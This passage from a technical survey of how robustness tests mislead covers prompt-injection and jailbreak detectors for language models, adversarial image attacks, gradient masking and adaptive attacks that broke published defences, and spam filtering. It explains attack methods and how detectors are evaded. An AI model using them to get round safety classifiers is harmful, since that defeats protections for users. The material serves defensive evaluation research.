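LLaDA-Guard classifies the text as unsafe if *s* is positive. Because every word contributes to the two probabilities, one suspicious phrase should have less influence on the verdict. After training on 40,000 examples from two public collections, LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 on seven other benchmarks, ahead of guard models built on stronger language models. It also raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that only looked unsafe. Those benchmarks are public too, but the result is good evidence that some of what guard models learn can carry over from one collection to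 another.

Fomin also tested transfer between types of attack by withholding every collection of the same type as the one under test, not just that collection.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy with one collection withheld | Accuracy with the whole type withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
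| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Guard models detected jailbreaks and hidden injections almost as well after training on other types of attack as after training on the same type. But accuracy was only 60% to 70% either way, far below the near-perfect scores on familiar collections. Detecting plain harmful requests depended much more on training with similar examples, probably because most other attacks in the data have a recognisable form, while these can be recognised only by their subject.

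Adding training examples can fix the cases a developer thought of but few others. Shire and Kim retrained their detectors with extra harmless prompts that resembled injections. This almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style, but the false-alarm rate on prompts from public collections remained far above the 10% target, even after they added more examples. They did not try adding examples like the public ones, which might have worked better.

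The benefit of varied training also depends on the language model a detector is based on. Fomin trained detectors on the internal activity of different language models, using the same data for each and leaving out InjecAgent, a collection of injections hidden in the output of software tools. The detector based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both had an AUC above 0.99 on familiar collections.

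## Image classifiers tested with attacks that search too weakly

A test can also mislead when it includes the right kind of attack but uses a poor method to find examples of it. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers have repeatedly re-tested each other's defences since 2017.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is usually too small to mislead a person. Much of the research uses two public collections of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes.

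### How the search works

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. The loss *L* measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label *y*. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each number were raised slightly. Thousands of tiny changes that all increase the loss can together change the label the classifier predicts.

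The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It moves every number by the same amount *ε* in the direction that increases the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

A single-step attack works well only if the loss keeps rising over the whole distance. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method's inventors meant it to show that neural networks behave largely linearly, not to produce strong attacks.

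An iterative attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + *α* · normalize(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

Here *α* is the step size, "normalize" gives the gradient a standard length, and "Proj" moves the image back inside the perturbation budget if the step took it outside. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

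Carlini and Wagner's own attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that gives the image a chosen wrong label *t*, by minimising

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x*′), where ℓ(*x*′) = max(max{*Z*(*x*′)ᵢ : *i* ≠ *t*} − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ, −*κ*)

The first term is the squared distance between the two images. *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ is the classifier's score for label *i* before it converts the scores to probabilities. ℓ is positive while another label outscores *t*, and stops falling once *t* leads by *κ*, so a larger *κ* produces more confident mistakes. The constant *c* balances the two aims, and the attack uses binary search to find a value large enough to change the label without changing the image more than necessary.

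### Ten detectors tested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner used this attack on ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, from seven papers of the previous year. One was the retrained digit classifier that Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had proposed. To build it, the developer trains an ordinary classifier, generates adversarial examples against it, and then trains a new network on the original and manipulated images, with all the manipulated ones labelled as an eleventh class.

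When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector, it caught nearly 100% of the images made by two weak attacks, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. It also caught nearly all the images that their own, much stronger attack made against the ordinary classifier, because nothing in the attack's objective steered the search away from the eleventh class. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the detector was secure. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained network, with the eleventh class as one more label to avoid, it always succeeded, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who had only a similar network did almost as well.

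The table compares this detector with four others. The last column shows how much larger the average change had to be, compared with an undefended classifier, when the attacker had the detector.

| What the defence relies on | Images | Attacker unaware of it | Extra change needed by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eleventh class | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 10% |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | 34% |
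| Blurring the image first | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | None |
| How typical the inner features are of the label | MNIST | Effective | 86% |
| Whether the output varies when parts of the network switch off at random | MNIST | 75% caught | 80% |
| The same | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | About 400% |

The detector that reads the inner layers caught 99% of images from the weak attacks. When the attack searched harder, it caught only 81% and raised many false alarms, even though the attacker had not yet tried to evade the detector.

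Randomly switching off parts of the network was the most effective defence, but the informed attack still beat it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attack had to change images five times as much, and the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on this defence had failed, with the detector catching 60% of the images. They traced the failure to the part of their objective that dealt with the detector. It used probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight could balance it against the size of the change. Their new objective required several fixed versions of the randomised network to all give the wrong label. Had they stopped at the first attempt, the detector would have seemed to resist informed attacks.

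Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST digit images. Its developers had found that manipulated digits contained more of certain patterns that are rare in ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the blank border around each digit, where the pixels are almost always exactly zero. The attacks had altered these pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST, an attack that avoided the rare patterns evaded the detector.

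### Gradient masking

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change in a colour usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show a gradient-based attack which way to change the image. Images that the classifier gets wrong still exist, and another method may find them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

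In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye joined Carlini and Wagner to examine nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers argued that their method withstood an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the methods masked gradients. The masking took three forms, and the team had a way round each:

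- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because of a step such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as normal but calculates the gradient as if a similar, smooth function had replaced that step.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence is random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become uselessly small or large in a very long calculation. The attacker restricts the search to images that this calculation would leave unchanged, and so avoids the need to differentiate through it.

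Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Its developers designed an attack for these rows that left the classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the encoding in their attack and reduced accuracy to 0% with the same budget. For a version also trained on adversarial examples, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.

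The developers' own results contained a sign of the problem. An attacker with full access to the defended network should do at least as well as one without it, but an attack with full access left the second version's accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images made on a different network reduced it to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
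- An attack without access to the network succeeds more often than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time, although such an attacker could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

These signs reveal a faulty search without requiring a better attack, although they may not reveal every case.

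The new attacks completely broke six of the seven defences, leaving the classifiers with between 0% and 9% accuracy. They partly broke the seventh, which was tested on MNIST and kept 55%. The two methods that did not mask gradients both trained on adversarial examples, and the team could not push their accuracy below what their developers had claimed.

Masking can also occur by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. The trained models were often so confident that the gradients rounded to exactly zero. A different loss function solved the problem.

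Researchers have made similar mistakes when testing privacy defences. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct images like those a classifier was trained on. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), researchers designed defences that alter the gradients these attacks use, but kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings. With simple adaptations, the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

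### Adaptive attacks that fell short

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks of their own design in almost no papers in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of their paper. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what its developers had claimed. They describe all thirteen evaluations as attempts at adaptive testing, but note that three of the papers did not analyse adaptive attacks, so about ten of the defences are evidence that developers' adaptive tests were too weak.

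The table shows what four of the original attacks lacked, and the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the team improved the attacks. The budgets differ between rows.

| Defence | What the original attack lacked | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity | Enough steps of sufficient size | 48% | 0% |
| k-Winners Take All | A smoothed estimate of the gradient | 50% | 0.16% |
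| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | An objective that matched the defence | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup Inference | Averaging over randomness at every step | 57% | 43.9% |

Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks to make different predictions, appeared robust mostly because its developers' attacks stopped searching too early. They used a range of standard attacks but ran each for only ten steps of a tenth of the maximum allowed perturbation, so an attack could reach that maximum only if every step went in the same direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three runs per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, published after the defence, fooled it on the remaining images.

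Asymmetrical Adversarial Training is a defence that has a separate detector for each label and consults only the one for the label that the classifier predicts. The original attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, which was much harder than necessary, and more steps would not have fixed this. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label and its detector at a time, and kept the best result.

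Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. Its developers tested it by averaging adversarial images that they had made without accounting for the blending. A later attack estimated the gradient of the whole defence at every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same kind of model without the blending scored 42.5%, so the robustness came almost entirely from the model's training on adversarial examples.

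In other papers, developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some attacks were also too complicated. One defence combined four measures into a score for each label, and its developers attacked the whole defence at once without success. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one measure had much influence. They targeted that measure, matched the resulting scores to those of ordinary images to get past a final check, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

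None of this required new attack techniques. The team warned against treating its attacks as templates, because for any attack someone can build an insecure defence that stops it. It also argued that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence, though AI agents have since begun to write some of them.

### Standard attacks and a public leaderboard

Hand-designed attacks take skill and make results hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore built AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are iterative gradient attacks with different loss functions, one searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one, called Square Attack, tries random changes without using the gradient. A defence counts as failing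 on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Results for one classifier, JEM-10, show why combining the attacks helps. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 47.6% on CIFAR-10, meaning that it labelled this share of test images correctly under attack. Used separately, the four attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.7%, 15.9%, 63.1% and 79.3%, and together they reduced it to 9.9%. A tester who used only Square Attack would have measured 79.3% and thought the classifier very robust.

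In 2021 Croce, Hein and colleagues described *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They wrote that more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness had already appeared, but it was still unclear which methods worked. They also invited adaptive attacks on the listed models, to discourage developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

A standard attack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues compared results on four defences that both they and AutoAttack's developers had tested. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on many defences that detect and reject adversarial images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared a new attack with the standard combination of attacks for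 the setting where an attacker may change only a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 models, the new attack broke 455 cases that the standard combination missed, and missed 263 that the combination broke.

A larger gap came to light in 2024, in a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced this in stages, using 100 test images:

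| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, but developed on a version that takes a simple average of the predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss function | 11.3% |

The defence had seemed promising partly because unlimited attacks on it produced recognisable features, such as a cat's when the target label was "cat". Robust models often have this property, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a model with very little robustness can have it too.

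An existing check would have exposed the weak test. The tester keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. Any attack that fails to find that example must be too weak. The attack from the original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time.

Testers can also make a defence look worse than it is. In the first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues, a bug let the attack change images by ten times the permitted amount, because each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang's team saved the finished images and used a separate program to check them against the original defence and data.

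Some defences hold up under careful testing. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined classifiers that compress and reconstruct each image before labelling it. One compression method resisted attacks that calculated gradients through it, but failed against attacks that used substitute gradients or none. Another, which reconstructs images with realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attack. Attacks using its true gradients were the most effective or nearly so, as expected when there is no gradient masking, although some masking appeared at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

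### Adversarial training and its limits

The most reliable improvement has come from adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. In the version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues published in 2018, training looks for the network settings *θ* that minimise

E[max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)]

where the maximum is over every change *δ* within the budget and E is the average over the training images. The developer cannot calculate this maximum exactly, so PGD searches for a bad case for each image and the network learns from it.

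A network adversarially trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks. The developers of thermometer encoding trained their network with an attack that could not get past the encoding. Under the new attack, that network was 30% accurate, compared with 47% for Mądry's network, which did not use the encoding.

Scores have risen a good deal since that 47%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the model with the best robust accuracy on each image collection. CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs.

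| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker can still make the leading model mislabel about a quarter of images within the perturbation budget, and the model makes many more mistakes on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier. Some of that difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

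All three records belong to models that use MeanSparse, a step that is added after adversarial training and itself masks gradients. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024, *MeanSparse*). This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the gradient zero in that range. On CIFAR-10 it raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%.

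Amini and colleagues used a much smaller network to check whether the gain was real. MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3% under Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and from 51.6% to 53.6% under an adaptive attack of 50 steps. These results suggest that the gain is not only due to masking. But the adaptive attack, as they describe it, did not use a smooth substitute for the added step, which had been a standard remedy since 2018. This leaves doubt about the gain of 1.57 points, but not about most of the 75.28% accuracy.

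Perfect accuracy may be impossible at this budget, because some attacked images confuse people too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that its best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. They also estimated that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, close to the human average of 90.46%, based on how it rose with more computation and better training data. If that estimate is right, the leading model has about 15 points left to gain against attackers who keep within the budget, rather than 25.

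## Image classifiers attacked outside the permitted pixel change

The robust accuracies on the RobustBench leaderboard apply to attackers who keep every colour value close to the original. An attacker who rotates a photograph, adds falling snow or sends a different photograph exceeds that limit, and a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes may do no better against such an attacker than an ordinary classifier.

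### How the limit works

Let *x* be an image, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and let *δ* be the list of changes. The usual test allows any image

*x*′ = *x* + *δ*, where ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

Work such as *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) still defines an attack this way, with *p* equal to ∞ or 2. For *p* = ∞, the norm is the largest change in the list, and for *p* = 2, it is the straight-line distance, √(Σ*δ*ᵢ²).

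With *p* = ∞ and the common budget of *ε* = 8/255, a colour value of 100 out of 255 may become anything from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may change at once, so the straight-line distance from the original image can reach 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

If the left half of a CIFAR-sized image is black and the right half is white, moving the image one pixel to the right turns the 32 pixels along the boundary between the halves from white to black, so 96 colour values change by the full 255. The largest change is 32 times the limit, and the straight-line distance is √96, or about 9.8, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Few people would notice the difference. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out that a small enough limit ensures that images look alike, but that images can also look alike when the change exceeds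 the limit.

Raising *ε* to include this one-pixel shift would not solve the problem, because *ε* would have to be 1, and the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction. The attack tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 combinations in all, and succeeded if any produced a wrong label. In the table, "pixel-trained" means adversarially trained against small pixel changes.

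| Images | Classifier | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Pixel-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against pixel changes lowered the digit classifier's accuracy under this attack and raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's by only three points. A person would notice a 30° turn, but the object remains recognisable. When the team put the CIFAR-10 images on a larger black canvas so that nothing fell off the edge, the ordinary classifier still scored only 6.6%, so lost corners do not explain the errors.

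The attacker needs very little skill. Trying ten random combinations, with no access to the network's workings, cut the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 19.4%.

Gradient search, the standard tool for pixel attacks, did much worse than this guessing. After 200 steps it only reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 62.7%, while the full grid reduced it to 2.8%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and position change, so the search gets stuck on minor peaks. A tester who reused the usual attack would have badly overestimated the classifier's resistance to rotation.

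Developers can train classifiers to cope with rotation. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, then took a vote over several transformed copies at test time. Accuracy against the full grid rose from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues ran two even simpler attacks on Mądry's digit classifier, which nobody had yet broken within its pixel limit. Changing only background pixels well away from the digit reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle typically took six tries to produce an error.

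### Attack types left out of training

A developer could add rotations to the training data, but the attacker might then use something else. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA to test for this situation, and the current version includes classifiers from 2023. It uses eight attacks that developers are not allowed to train on. One adds snowflakes and adjusts the brightness of each, one overlays a wood-grain pattern, one warps the image and one covers it with coloured polygons. The others imitate pixelation, compression, a corrupted file and a patterned obstruction.

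Each attack has its own settings, and a gradient search looks for the settings that cause an error. The score is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks:

(1/8) Σ Acc(*A*, *ε*_A)

where *ε*_A limits the strength of attack *A*. The team checked with human viewers that the images remained recognisable at the strength used for the main results.

| Classifier | Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack at 4/255 | Mean of the eight | Lowest of the eight |
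|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | No adversarial training, extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | No adversarial training, large-scale unlabelled data | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

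Pixel training helped somewhat against unfamiliar attacks, raising ResNet-50's mean from 1.6% to 10.0%. But ConvNeXt-V2-large, which the pixel attack fooled every time, had a mean nearly twice as high. Someone choosing between the two by their pixel scores would pick the pixel-trained ResNet-50, even though it did worse against the unfamiliar attacks.

Much of this difference comes from the networks' size and training data. An ordinary ConvNeXt had a mean of 9.7%, while a pixel-trained one of about the same size had 22.3%. So pixel training helps when the networks are similar, but the pixel score alone is a poor way to compare networks that differ in size or training data.

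The last column matters more if the attacker can choose the method. The pixel-trained ResNet-50 kept 23.9% accuracy against the wood grain but only 0.7% against the polygons.

Kaufmann and colleagues also recommend training with a limit on straight-line distance instead of a limit on each pixel, because it raised ResNet-50's mean accuracy across eight attacks to 13.9%. That advantage comes entirely from the compression attack, where accuracy was 39.7% instead of 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, straight-line training averages 10.2% and pixel training 10.4%. A ranking based on eight attacks can therefore depend on a single one. The evidence for broader training is better. On CIFAR-10, combining pixel training at a limit of 4/255 with PixMix, a method that blends training images with complex patterns, raised the mean from 37.3% to 45.1%.

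### Pictures with no limit at all

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker may change an image. A defender submits a program that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The attacker has complete access to the program and may submit any picture. If a panel of at least three people unanimously agrees that the picture clearly shows a bird, and the program answers "bicycle", the defence loses. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins the main prize. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

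The paper is a proposal and gives no results from the contest, but it shows why the organisers did not trust fixed attacks. They planned a warm-up round with two pixel attacks and one that rotates and shifts the image. A few lines of code that add random noise to the image and round the output to 0 or 1 completely stopped both pixel attacks, without making the classifier any better at telling birds from bicycles. The noise disrupts the attack that searches along the boundary between two labels, and the rounding hides the gradient that the other uses.

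Attackers now have better tools for making such pictures. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) steers each step towards an image that the classifier mislabels. Because the diffusion model learned from real photographs, the result tends to look like one. According to the paper's review of earlier work, attacks from 2018 that used an older type of image generator produced images of limited quality.

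Later attacks have fewer requirements. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generates images from a text description, whereas earlier diffusion attacks needed a starting photograph and often produced distorted pictures without one. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that relies only on whether the classifier's decision has changed, and reports high success on ImageNet classifiers.

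*ObjectAdv* (2026) edits only the main object in a photograph and reports an average success rate of 99.2% when the attacker has full access to the classifier. Ordinary pixel attacks also fool undefended classifiers nearly every time, so results against defended classifiers are more relevant. Against those, *ObjectAdv* reports an improvement of 5% over earlier attacks.

Success rates of this kind also require a check that the picture still shows what it should. ObjectAdv scores 0.914 on a standard measure of similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical. This suggests a modest edit, but Brown's contest would ask people to name the object. Many attacks that researchers call unrestricted still start from a photograph and try to stay close to it. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), for example, lists minimal differences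 from the original among the attacker's aims. Such attacks exceed the pixel limit but don't use all the freedom Brown and colleagues had in mind.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Some images fool classifiers with no attacker involved. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object from public websites and discarded a photograph if either of two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled it correctly or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and picked clear images by hand. The classifier check cut 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes cut those to 1,452, and hand selection left 80.

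Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly for the 200 kinds of object in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, while the team estimated human accuracy at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, also scored about 2%, so the difficulty was not limited to ResNet-50. Many of the errors seemed to come from relying on colour, texture or background, such as labelling a picture "nail" because it showed wood.

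An adversarially trained classifier scored 1.68%, so pixel training did not correct these mistakes. The low score does not show that pixel training made things worse, because the selection had already pushed scores close to zero. Different network designs helped much more, and the best in the study's later results, from about 2021, reached 28.2%.

Researchers use the word "natural" both for these photographs and for images that an attacker generates to look ordinary. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, for instance, apply the term "natural adversarial examples" to pictures made from random noise. The two provide different evidence about a defence:

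- A generated image that fools a defended classifier shows that someone with that tool and that much access can beat the defence. It does not show how often the classifier errs in normal use.
- An unaltered photograph that fools the classifier shows a mistake that needs no attacker. A detector that looks for traces of manipulation has nothing to find in it.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs in ImageNet-A because classifiers failed on them, so it does not measure the error rate in normal use either. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains that ObjectNet, another test set, avoids this problem by deliberately varying backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

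An attacker can also send unaltered photographs until the classifier mislabels one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this attack easier. The leading robust classifier for CIFAR-10 mislabels 6.4% of unaltered test images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. An attacker choosing images at random would need about 16 tries on average against the robust classifier and 200 against the ordinary one.

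### Whether real attackers keep to small changes

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the pixel limit matches hardly any real threat. By their count, more than fifty recent papers gave the attacker a random image and allowed only slight changes to it. They asked what attackers of real systems can do, and found five cases.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody could detect | None found |
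| A given image with any change that preserves its content | A pirate stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | An advertisement that a spammer designs as an image |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

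People who watch a pirated stream know it is illegal and will put up with a visible border, so the pirate gains nothing by making the change invisible. In other cases, a less noticeable attack might last longer before someone stops it, but the attacker can still use an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

Researchers often justified their work with the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal with no knowledge of machine learning could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A car has to handle missing signs anyway, because wind blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues also question whether anyone should want a sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on real signs.

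This argument is strongest against claims that a pixel defence makes a particular product secure. The pixel test is still useful, because a classifier that fails it is also vulnerable under most looser rules. Small pixel changes preserve an image's content, so an attacker with more freedom can always use them. However, passing the test does not rule out failure against other changes, such as a rotation.

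### The case for a narrow problem

The same paper contains much of the reply. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote it, had helped introduce the pixel limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. If a photograph shows a cat, every image within a small enough distance of it also shows a cat, so a computer can test millions of altered images without anyone labelling them. In Brown's contest, several people must judge each picture, because no formula can decide whether an arbitrary change has preserved an image's content.

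Proofs also need an exact rule. A mathematician can try to prove that no *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* changes the label of a given image, because the condition defines which images the proof must cover. Nobody can write such a condition for the set of all pictures that clearly show a bird.

Even within the permitted pixel change, defences were harder to evaluate than the problem's inventors had hoped, as the broken defences of 2017 and 2018 showed. Finding the worst change within the limit is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Gilmer and colleagues also say that the best solutions had not carried over to other kinds of attack. Later results on ImageNet-UA suggest a milder conclusion, since training against such pixel changes gave a little protection against all but a few unfamiliar attacks.

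Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give errors on unaltered images. He argued that developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose a classifier accordingly. Suppose a fraction *q* of inputs comes from attackers and all mistakes are equally costly. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *c* points and raises it under attack by *r* points, it is worthwhile when

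*q* > *c*/(*c* + *r*)

The leading robust classifier for CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points less accurate than an ordinary classifier on unaltered images and about 75 points more accurate under pixel attack, if the ordinary classifier scores close to zero there. It improves overall accuracy once attackers send more than about 7% of inputs. The older pixel-trained classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested lost 12.4 points on unaltered images and gained only 3.2 against rotations and shifts. If attackers used rotations and shifts, they would have to send more than 79% of inputs before that classifier improved overall accuracy.

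As a compromise, Gilmer and colleagues suggested defining several families of changes that preserve an image's content and keeping some of them out of training. ImageNet-UA follows this plan, and a computer can score it. But each of its eight attacks has a formula and a strength limit, and an attacker can use a different one. Gilmer and colleagues expected such tests to fall short against an intelligent opponent, partly because networks usually withstand random changes better than changes chosen to fool them.

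## Spam filters and senders who learned to write like ordinary mail

Most of the attacks on image classifiers came from researchers who wanted to test a defence. Spam filters face people who make money by getting past them, so the history of spam shows what real attackers do once a defence stops their crude attacks. In the mid-1990s administrators blocked spam with simple keyword rules, and later shared blocklists of known sources. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, after spamming became an industry in the mid-2000s, defenders moved to classifiers trained on mail pooled from many organisations.

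### How the filter adds up evidence

Researchers had applied statistics to spam by 1998, but the method spread after the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Graham had first spent about six months writing rules for individual features of spam. A rule looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged 1.2% of his other mail. However, he could not catch the last few percent of spam without flagging more legitimate mail.

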